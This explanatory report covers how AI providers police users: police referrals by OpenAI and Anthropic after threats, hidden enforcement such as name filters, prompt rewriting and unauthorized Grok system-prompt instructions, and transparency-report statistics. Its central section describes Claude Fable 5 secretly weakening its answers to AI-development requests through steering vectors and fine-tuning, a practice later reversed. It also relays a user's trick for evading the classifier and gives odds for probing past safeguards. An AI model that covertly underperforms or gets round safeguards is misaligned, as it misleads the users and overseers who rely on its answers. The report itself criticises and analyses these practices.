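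The Raine case is still pending. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

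### Tumbler Ridge

In the Canadian case, people at OpenAI did read the flagged conversations. Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot and killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Six of the victims were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic.

OpenAI had banned her account about eight months earlier. Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, which set off automated alerts, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Israel National News. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI said its abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities".

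The case then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI said in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it found a violation and banned the account, but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. The Journal reported that some employees urged OpenAI to notify the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it.

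OpenAI's threshold at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came eight months after the ban, so the company may well have been right that nothing was imminent in June. But a test of imminence is poorly suited to someone who keeps describing shootings and might become dangerous over the following year.

Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only later, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, only after the shooting.

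Nobody can know whether an earlier report would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report in June 2025 would have given them new information, which might have affected later decisions about her access to guns. But they knew of some of the danger and were still unable to prevent the shooting.

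The Canadian government summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) reports that Solomon was disappointed by the lack of substantial new safety protocols, and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would regulate if OpenAI didn't change. Days later, OpenAI sent Solomon the letter, which is also in the AI Incident Database. The company wrote that under its new protocol it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The new criteria cover some cases with only a "potential risk of imminent violence".

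OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and referrals to local support services. The public learned only afterward that the company had changed its criteria for police referrals, which can send officers to a user's home. Global News asked exactly when OpenAI had made the change and got no answer.

On March 4, Solomon asked Altman to apply the new standard to old cases. Altman confirmed that OpenAI was reviewing "previously flagged cases", according to Solomon's statement in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that the minister wanted the company to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year. These could be very different tasks. If "cases" means accounts that human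 reviewers had already examined, there may be few enough for a small team to reread. A year of automated flags would include far more false alarms.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

Two of Anthropic's reports to police became public in late summer and autumn of 2026. Both followed messages in which a user claimed to have a gun and named a target.

On a Friday in August, a user told Claude he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target, according to a police report obtained by The San Francisco Standard and described by Brinsa. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday at 9 a.m. and banned the account. A spokesperson told the newspaper the safeguards process had worked as intended. The man said he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had not arrested him.

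The other report led to an arrest in Florida. On September 26 a woman allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin, drawing on the arrest report and local news coverage, wrote that Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, and that human reviewers read them because they were so severe and then reported them to the police. Deputies arrested the woman at home. On September 30 prosecutors filed a felony charge under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of mass shootings or terrorism. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary".

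Investigators wrote that Anthropic monitors for "key phrases", but Anthropic describes the system as classifiers, so the police wording shouldn't be taken as a technical account. The arrest report shows more clearly than the privacy policy that people read some flagged chats before the company contacts the police.

Both cases also seem to fit OpenAI's narrower criterion, since both users threatened other people and claimed to have a weapon. So they don't show how far below that level Anthropic would go. The San Francisco case is also unusual because the alleged target was the company's own chief executive, and Anthropic may have taken that threat more seriously than one against a stranger.

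In the San Francisco case, Anthropic contacted the police almost four days after the message, and it is unclear why. Its reviewers may have read the message on Friday and spent the weekend deciding, or they may not have seen it until Tuesday. A slow decision and a slow review queue would need different fixes, and either delay could be too long if a threat were imminent.

The public learned of these reports because a newspaper obtained the police record of one, and the other led to an arrest. Reports that the police looked into and dropped are much less likely to become known, so the known cases give a poor idea of how often Anthropic's suspicions are justified.

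### Whether providers should report more users

The main argument for reporting more is that it could prevent deaths. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had months to tell the police about the user. Friends, teachers and strangers can report a threatening post on social media, but the provider may be the only one who sees a threat in a private chat. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* stresses that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the shooter's activity and that some wanted to call the police. Edelson is the law firm that represents the Raine family, so it has an interest in showing that OpenAI knew enough to act.

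In a separate lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, reporting will remain largely voluntary unless legislators require it.

The number of users is a reason for caution about loosening the standard for police reports. OpenAI reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2026. If one in a million wrote something each week that a looser standard required the company to report, the police would receive about 900 reports a week. Many would concern fiction, jokes or anger that the user would never act on. The provider can reverse an unjustified ban, frustrating as it is, but it can't undo a visit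 from armed officers or an arrest.

The San Francisco user said he was joking, and the woman in Florida compared her use of AI to keeping a diary. Whether or not they were telling the truth, people do write in diaries about violence they never intend to commit, and a reviewer who has only the text may be unable to tell such writing from a real plan. Edelson also relays OpenAI's objection that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrive unannounced.

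People who fear that a chatbot will call the police might also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and then the chatbot can't suggest a crisis line. This is plausible but hard to measure, because people who decide not to write leave no record. OpenAI cited privacy when it decided in 2025 not to refer self-harm cases to the police, and it gave no figures on how users would react.

When a teenager is at risk of self-harm, notifying the parents is an alternative to a police report. According to the Raine complaint, Adam wrote to ChatGPT that he wanted someone to find out what he was planning and try to stop him. A message to his parents might have let them do that. Notifying parents would not be safe for every teenager, since some are in danger from their own families, but the parental notifications that OpenAI has since introduced address cases like his more directly than a lower threshold for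 police reports would.

For threats against others, the case for telling the police is strongest when a user names a target and claims to have a weapon, as in both known Anthropic cases. The decision is harder for users like Van Rootselaar, who described violence for days without showing what OpenAI considered imminent planning. Geist, a Canadian law professor, favors more transparency over more police reporting. The two are compatible, and OpenAI's review of old cases could provide evidence for both by showing how many people the looser standard would have led OpenAI to report. Follow-up could show how many of them later hurt someone. OpenAI has committed to transparency about its police referrals and plans a Community Safety Report, but the total number of referrals would not show either figure.

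## Rules applied without telling the user

Users know when they have been banned, but they may never notice smaller actions, such as a provider rewriting their request or sending it to a different model. How hard these actions are to notice depends mostly on what the user gets back.

### What the user receives

Hidden enforcement is easiest to notice when it causes an unexplained refusal. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with a generic error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". A handful of other names had the same effect, including those of Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier invented accusations against both men. OpenAI told The Guardian in December 2024 that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block. Users could see that something had stopped the answer,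 but they had to guess that it was a filter on names.

A provider can also rewrite the prompt before the model reads it. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E 2 would show a more diverse range of people when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. To find out how, users asked for a person holding a sign, without saying what the sign should say. New Scientist reported that some signs came back with the word "black" or "female", which suggested that OpenAI was adding such words to the end of prompts. With the next version, DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrote prompts for several purposes, including removing the names of public figures, but users could read the rewritten text.

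Secret instructions shape an answer without changing the user's words. In February 2025, users asked Grok 3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most misinformation. Its displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the instruction without approval and xAI had removed it. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change and began publishing its system prompts. If both explanations are true, one employee could impose an undisclosed rule on many users without the company's managers knowing.

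Sometimes a different model answers from the one the user chose. ChatGPT began moving sensitive messages to another model in September 2025. OpenAI had already announced that it would soon send some conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, which it expected to handle them better. That didn't help someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its style and suddenly got flatter replies. Only users who already suspected a switch had a reason to ask ChatGPT which model was active.

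Degradation is the hardest kind to notice because the model the user chose still answers the question. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic itself described the practice.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for general use and has more safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic named three subjects on which classifiers would send requests to the older Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It promised to tell users whenever this happened. Anthropic described a fourth restriction only in the 319-page system card.

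This restriction covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems behind a model's first and largest round of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. For these requests, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective at the task instead of switching to another model, and users would not see that a safeguard was active. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it at length, as do other writers.

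The hidden limits were separate from Anthropic's measures against distillation, although some press reports, including WinBuzzer's, mistakenly called them a safeguard against it. In the original passage, Anthropic contrasted the hidden limits with the distillation measures, which were visible, and the revised card still lists the two separately. The hidden limits also depended on what a request was about, while someone distilling Claude might ask about anything, even cooking or tax law, just to collect the answers.

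Anthropic gave prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of its methods. Prompt modification means changing the text the model reads, as in the DALL-E 2 case.

A steering vector acts inside a language model, which represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can record these lists for texts that show some trait and for texts that don't, then subtract the second average from the first. The result, v, is a direction that roughly corresponds to the trait. As the model writes its answer, the provider adds αv to h, where α sets how strongly to push toward the trait or, if α is negative, away from it. If v stood for detailed engineering advice, a negative α would tend to produce vaguer answers.

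Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves unchanged most or all of the model's original weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a common version, the provider adds the product of two thin matrices, B × A, to a large weight matrix W. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it holds 64 million numbers. If B is 8,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,000, together they hold 256,000 numbers, 0.4 percent as many. A provider can apply an add-on this small to one request and not to the next.

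In the passage, Anthropic did not specify which method it would use for which requests or how much worse the answers would be. Some context remains in Section 7.6 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, on the model's possible welfare. Early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase apparent distress relative to the model without safeguards. Repeated reasoning failures might also have made users suspicious, so the launched version was probably harder to notice than the prototypes.

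Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Within those organizations, the affected share could be much higher. If they produced 0.1 percent of all requests and received all of the weakened answers, Anthropic would have weakened 30 percent of their answers. If they used Claude ten times as heavily as the average organization, and so produced 1 percent of requests, the share would still have been 3 percent.

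The hidden limits also undermined a claim in the launch announcement. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which were more than 95 percent of the total. Sessions with secretly weakened answers had no fallback, so the claim covered them too. It was wrong for those sessions unless Anthropic weakened Mythos 5 in the same way.

### The objections and the reversal

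Critics began objecting within hours of the launch, though not all to the same thing. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, mainly attacked the secrecy, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible safeguards, but asked why it didn't downgrade AI research requests in the same way.

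Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that others objected to the rule itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would hinder the use of AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Judging by Anthropic's examples, that is unlikely for most medical work, but researchers had no way to check whether the limits affected them.

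Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, was concerned about how the policy would look and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. The criticism carried weight, perhaps because Ball usually takes AI safety concerns seriously.

Anthropic agreed to change the policy on June 10, the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made the wrong tradeoff, and apologized. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer statement, in which Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "every time it happens" and that API users would get a reason for each refusal.

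On June 11, Anthropic revised the system card and added a changelog. Section 1.5, which used to describe hidden limits, now describes a fallback. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier safeguards. The changelog shows that an earlier version existed, but Section 1.5 no longer gives the 0.03 percent estimate or names the three methods. Anyone who wants those details has to find a copy of the original or rely on people who quoted it.

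The reversal addressed Lambert's main objection almost exactly, but it left the rule in place. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but still wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### How Claude models now announce a fallback

Anthropic applies the visible version to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and uses similar classifiers on Opus 5.5. All four models now send flagged requests about frontier model development to Opus 5, which has no such classifiers.

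After the apps show the notice, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, and the user can edit the request or choose another model, according to Anthropic. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic treats as a form of distillation, no longer trigger a switch to the weaker model.

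Developers who use the API get more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out the possible responses:

| What happens | What the developer's software receives |
|---|---|
| Anthropic blocks a request and the developer has set up no fallback | A refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm" |
| Another model answers the blocked request | The answer, the name of the model that wrote it, and a marker where the switch happened |
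| A later message in that conversation goes straight to the fallback model | The answer and the model's name, but no marker |
| A refusal fits none of the named categories | A refusal whose category stays permanently empty |

Anthropic can keep sending messages straight to the fallback model for about an hour after a switch. A developer who checks only for the marker would miss those messages.

Many users thought Fable 5 had become weaker after Anthropic suspended access to it and then restored it in July, according to a post on a personal blog, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). Paddo writes that an outside benchmarking firm traced the change to a classifier that was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said when it restored the model that it would notify users of such switches, but some people may have overlooked the notices, or seen only test scores and answers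 in other products.

People can measure the effect of a visible fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent, Fable 5 scored 84.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7. Anthropic reported that safety refusals sent 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8. It could publish that figure next to the score because each switch left a record. Customers could not have counted how often the hidden limits applied.

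Fallback can also affect how safely the system behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports tests of the model with its classifiers and fallbacks active, including a switch to Opus 5 for blocked AI research requests. Behavior was slightly worse on several measures because a less well-aligned model sometimes took over, though that model was also less capable of helping with anything dangerous.

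### Does hiding a safeguard make it narrower?

Anthropic said it hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which makes it catch more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic said this had let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

Hiding a safeguard does make it harder to probe. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of the possible wordings of a restricted request, and its mistakes are independent. Someone who tries 22 wordings has a 90 percent chance that at least one gets through. If the safeguard is visible, they can see which wording worked and use it again. If it is hidden, they have to work out which of the 22 answers are reliable, when about 20 have been weakened.

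People started sharing such workarounds soon after the launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes a user who claimed that Fable 5 would help with research on the inner workings of AI models as long as the user kept mentioning safety and never wrote "improve". The user may have been joking, but a visible fallback would let someone discover a trick like this.

Secrecy adds less protection when people can easily judge the answer they get. Someone who asks for training code can run and time it, or put the same question to another model. A rival laboratory with many engineers is well placed to run such tests, especially after reading in the system card that the safeguard exists, while a graduate student is not. According to thezvi, Anthropic said its main targets were foreign adversaries, so the secrecy probably worked best on the people it was least worried about.

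The claim about false positives is harder to assess because the 0.03 percent figure was an estimate of how much traffic the limits would affect, not of how many of those requests were harmless. If real frontier development made up 0.01 percent of traffic, at least two in three of the affected requests would have been false alarms. Anthropic asks users to report wrong flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, but users can't report flags they don't know about, so hiding the limits also removed a good way for Anthropic to find its mistakes.

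When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that false positives would rise. But by September 2026, it listed frontier model development, along with biology and reasoning extraction, among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic has not published the rates, so the visible version may still make more mistakes than the hidden one did, and it may be easier to evade. Still, a visible safeguard can evidently be fairly precise by Anthropic's own standards, and the company achieved this in about three months.

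Anthropic also tries to discourage people from probing its safeguards in a way that doesn't require secrecy. In those three categories, it charges for requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words), a probe of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, so 10,000 probes cost $100. That would hardly deter a rival laboratory, although longer probes cost more, and one containing 100,000 tokens of code would cost a dollar. Users pay even when Anthropic blocks a request by mistake. Anthropic also keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

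A delayed notice might have been a reasonable compromise. If Anthropic had told users about a weakened answer a day later, probing would have been much slower, but users could still have objected to mistakes and known which answers to check again.

### What users lose when they can't see a safeguard

Someone who sees a fallback can reword the request, complain or take the work to another company. With the hidden limits, they would have had no reason to do so. Suppose a university team asks Fable 5 how to speed up its training code, and the weakened answer leaves out the best method. The team may conclude that no better method exists, spend weeks on slow experiments, and pay the full Fable price for the advice. Opus 4.8 might have left out the same method, but the team would have known that a weaker model had answered.

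Secrecy also affects people whose answers the provider never weakens. Suppose the provider weakens 1 percent of its answers about machine learning, and that half of the weakened answers and 10 percent of the others are poor. The safeguard would then account for about 5 percent of the poor answers, or about 0.15 percent if the provider weakened only 0.03 percent of answers. In either case, a user who blamed the safeguard for a poor answer would almost always be wrong, but would have no easy way to find out.

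thezvi argues that a visible safeguard can do less damage than a hidden one, even if it triggers ten times as often. The hidden limits might affect 0.03 percent of queries and still make users worry about 3 percent of them. Those numbers are guesses, but the reaction in June suggests the worry spread well beyond the few organizations Anthropic expected the limits to affect.

The same post, however, makes a good case that hidden influence on answers is normal. Every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects or handle them cautiously, and users seldom know exactly how this changes an answer. But these trained habits are part of the model everyone uses, so others can learn from one person's test. A limit that switches on only for certain requests can affect someone's work without having appeared in the test, which is also why it worried people who evaluate models.

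Anthropic was right to reverse its decision. Nobody outside the company could verify that secrecy reduced false positives, and it gave users less reason to trust any answer about AI development. Secrecy is easier to defend when a notice would warn someone dangerous, such as during a police investigation into a planned attack. Even then, a provider can openly refuse the request while keeping the investigation secret.

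### Competitive, reputational and legal motives

Anthropic defended the rule on safety grounds, arguing that Claude could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who may lack comparable safeguards. The company also had a competitive interest. It calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards" in the heading of Section 7.6, and describes the category in its API documentation as requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Fortune reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

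Both motives would lead to much the same rule, so the rule alone can't show which one mattered more. Exemptions would be better evidence, because a company that wanted only to slow down careless developers could exempt careful ones. Anthropic offers looser safeguards to security professionals and life-science organizations it has vetted, but its help page on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mentions no such program for AI developers. This suggests competition played a part, though Anthropic may also doubt it could reliably vet a rival's safety practices. In any case, thezvi considers it legitimate for Anthropic to protect its model from competitors.

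A competitive motive explains the rule better than it explains the secrecy, because Anthropic could have protected its position with a visible block, as it does now. Anthropic said that making a visible safeguard robust takes time, which suggests that it kept the limits hidden partly to launch sooner. An early launch is worth a lot of money, so this technical reason was also partly commercial. Hidden limits would also have led to fewer complaints about blocked requests at launch, but there is no evidence that Anthropic chose them for that reason.

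Anthropic probably did not want to keep the rule itself secret, because it published a description on the day of the launch. But it discussed the three visible safeguards at length in its announcement and described this one only in the system card, where few customers would look. It may have done so to protect its reputation, or because it believed 0.03 percent of traffic was too little to mention. Reputation is a more obvious motive in the Grok case, where the instruction, whoever added it, shielded xAI's owner from criticism.

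Legal risk is a more likely motive for the blocked names in ChatGPT. Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation, and a notice explaining why ChatGPT would not discuss him could have drawn attention to the false claims he complained about. With Fable 5, secrecy could have created legal risk, because customers were paying for a model that Anthropic sometimes weakened without telling them. Describing the practice in the system card may have reduced that risk.

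Anthropic could support its technical explanation by publishing the false-positive rates it measured for the hidden safeguard and the visible one that replaced it. If the hidden version was only slightly more accurate, a faster launch would be the more convincing reason for the secrecy.

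## What providers' transparency reports count and leave out

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the six months before. Misuse of Claude may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it or stricter about what it punishes. The published totals fit all three explanations, because they count bans without estimating how many users broke the rules.

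### The latest figures

AI companies publish most of these figures voluntarily, and each chooses its own units and periods. Anthropic's Transparency Hub and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* give half-yearly totals, while Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* covers a calendar year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a quarterly count of child-safety reports. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) gives Google's count for just 30 days. xAI supplied its figures in a letter from one of its executives to a US senator (Fernández, 2026). OpenAI announced its police referrals in a separate post, which *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail.

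| Company and period | Figure | Unit | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | Accounts banned | Reasons for the bans |
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2026 | 398,000 and 42,000 | Appeals, and bans overturned | When the bans took place |
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2026 | 15,079 | Reports to NCMEC | Number of users reported |
| OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2026 | 126,597 | Reports to NCMEC | Totals for bans and appeals |
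| OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2026 | 794 | Government requests for user data | What the investigations concerned |
| OpenAI, Jul–Sep 2026 | Over 200 | Referrals to the police | Countries, outcomes, earlier totals |
| Google, 30 days to Aug 2026 | 53,000 | Reports to NCMEC | Gemini's share |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 111,931 | Reports to NCMEC | Copilot's share |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 22,651 | Accounts suspended, blocked or restricted over child abuse material | Number of appeals |
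| Meta, Oct–Dec 2025 | Over 2.6 million | Reports to NCMEC | The Meta AI assistant's share |
| xAI, Jan 1–Apr 22, 2026 | Over 127,000 | Reports to NCMEC | Bans, appeals, number of users reported |

Reports to NCMEC are the only measure that all six companies give. Anthropic sends about 2,500 a month, Microsoft 9,300, OpenAI 21,000, xAI 35,000, Google 53,000 and Meta 870,000.

That order is weak evidence of whose AI attracts the most abuse. Meta's total covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, where people send each other pictures. Microsoft's covers a list of services that includes OneDrive, Outlook and Xbox. The list doesn't include Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but it isn't exhaustive. About 11 percent of Google's reports contained at least one file that its software had tagged as AI-generated. But Google tags such files no matter whose AI made them, so the figure doesn't show how often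 people misuse Gemini.

OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to compare because both mainly offer AI models, but they may not count the same things. OpenAI reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads, while Anthropic's hub describes detecting material that users upload. OpenAI may also file several reports about one user or one image, and it counts follow-up information as another report. OpenAI's total is eight times Anthropic's, but these counting rules and ChatGPT's larger number of users may each account for part of the difference.

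More reports don't necessarily help the police. Senator Grassley (2026), who wrote to xAI, relayed NCMEC's warning that millions of the reports it receives each year lack critical data, which can make them useless to investigators. NCMEC told xAI in late 2025 that the company's reports lacked useful details. By January 10, 2026, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information, according to Fernández.

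The number of government requests measures how often the authorities ask a company for data, so it reveals little about how the company enforces its own rules. OpenAI received 309 requests in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. It disclosed data in response to 209 of the 309, but to only one of the ten emergency requests among them.

### How many users broke the rules?

A transparency report that gives only the number of bans doesn't show what share of rule-breakers the provider caught. Suppose a provider correctly bans 10,000 people in six months. That is 50 percent of rule-breakers if 20,000 people broke its rules, but only 1 percent if 1,000,000 did.

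The number of bans depends on how many people break the rules (V), what share of them the provider catches (c), and its precision (p), the share of bans that are correct:

bans = (V × c) / p

If 20,000 people break a provider's rules and it catches half of them without banning anyone innocent, it bans 10,000 people. That total doubles if the number of violators doubles, if the provider catches all of them, if it starts banning one innocent person for every guilty one, or if a stricter rule turns another 20,000 people into violators. A headline about a doubling of bans would fit all four cases, though only better detection is clearly good news.

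To tell these cases apart, a reader would need several other figures:

- Total traffic, to see whether enforcement simply grew along with use.
- The number of flags and what followed them. If 400,000 flags led to 10,000 bans, it matters whether reviewers dismissed the other 390,000 or never looked at them.
- The error rate among bans, ideally from a second review of a random sample.
- Appeals, and the share that succeeded.
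- An estimate of the cases that the provider missed.

The number of missed cases is the hardest figure to obtain, because even a large sample gives only a rough estimate of a very rare harm. A provider could have experts check a random sample of 100,000 conversations from a billion it had not flagged. If they found two real cases, the best estimate would be 20,000 missed cases in the full billion. But with only two cases in the sample, the plausible range would run from about 2,400 to 72,000.

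Google's automated systems found 99.57 percent of the content it reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, which shows that Google rarely depends on users to report such material. Brooks wrote that the figure demonstrates the technology's efficacy, but the calculation excludes material that neither software nor users found, so the percentage would be the same however much Google had missed. Microsoft's equivalent figure, 99.73 percent, has the same limitation.

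Companies have published better measures for other products. Xbox scanned 14.8 billion pieces of content in 2025 and found that 2.5 percent were harmful or broke its rules, according to Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals Safety Data For 2025* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates how common several kinds of banned content are on Facebook and Instagram. It also puts Meta's enforcement precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. For each policy area, it lists how much content Meta acted on and how much it later restored.

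Even these measures need careful reading. A precision of 91 percent means that about one enforcement action in 11 was a mistake. In March 2026, Meta instead reported its mistakes as a share of everything people had posted in a quarter, which gave a much smaller figure: less than 0.1 percent of hundreds of billions of items. If the total was 200 billion, that could still mean up to 200 million wrongful removals. Meta also attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to a change in reviewer training that affected how reviewers labeled the samples. An outsider can still learn much more from these figures than from a count of bans, but none of them covers the Meta AI assistant.

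### What Anthropic's numbers show over time

Anthropic has published the same three measures of bans for four half-year periods, so its reports best show how much readers can learn from a series of totals.

| | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
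| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturned bans rose 25-fold, so the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Either Anthropic made more mistakes in the bans that people contested, or its reviewers became more willing to reverse them. The figures don't show which, and the hub doesn't explain the increase, though it should.

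Appeals are also a poor guide to the overall error rate. If the contested bans were typical, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be wrong. They probably aren't typical, since someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But an innocent person who loses a free account may not bother to appeal either.

Comparing companies by how often they reverse their decisions is just as risky. Microsoft reinstated 15.08 percent of the accounts it had acted on over child abuse material, while Anthropic overturned 0.37 percent of all its bans. Microsoft's figure covers a single offense, and people who lose years of email and photographs have a strong reason to appeal, so the difference doesn't mean Anthropic is 40 times as accurate.

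Part of the rise in bans could come from a wider definition. In August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so the total can now include people banned only for using Claude from an unsupported country. It isn't clear whether Anthropic counted such bans before it changed the wording.

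A banned account also doesn't necessarily correspond to one person. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes one operation in Pakistan that mass-produced about 575,000 social media accounts. A similar operation aimed at Claude would have made up 40 percent of Anthropic's bans in late 2025. A few dozen operations that mass-produce accounts could therefore explain most of the increase, but there is no public evidence that they do.

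A breakdown of bans by reason would help. The limited evidence suggests that the most alarming kinds of misuse account for few of them. In a study of cyberattacks, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. If these were all of its cybersecurity bans for the year, they would make up less than 0.1 percent of all its bans.

The child-safety figures show how useful a breakdown can be. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, 5,005 in the second half, and then 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. The change of unit makes the last increase hard to measure. During this period, Anthropic also added a classifier for new images, so one might put the rise down to better detection. But the classifier accounts for only 2,018 of the latest reports, and 12,614 came from matching uploads against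 known images. The new classifier therefore explains little of the rise, which leaves more uploads, more scanning or changes in how Anthropic counts. (The three published subtotals add up to 14,825, and the hub doesn't explain the other 254.)

### More than 200 police referrals

OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter. As Rijo noted, OpenAI didn't specify in the post which countries or agencies received them, how many involved threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Nor did it say there how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

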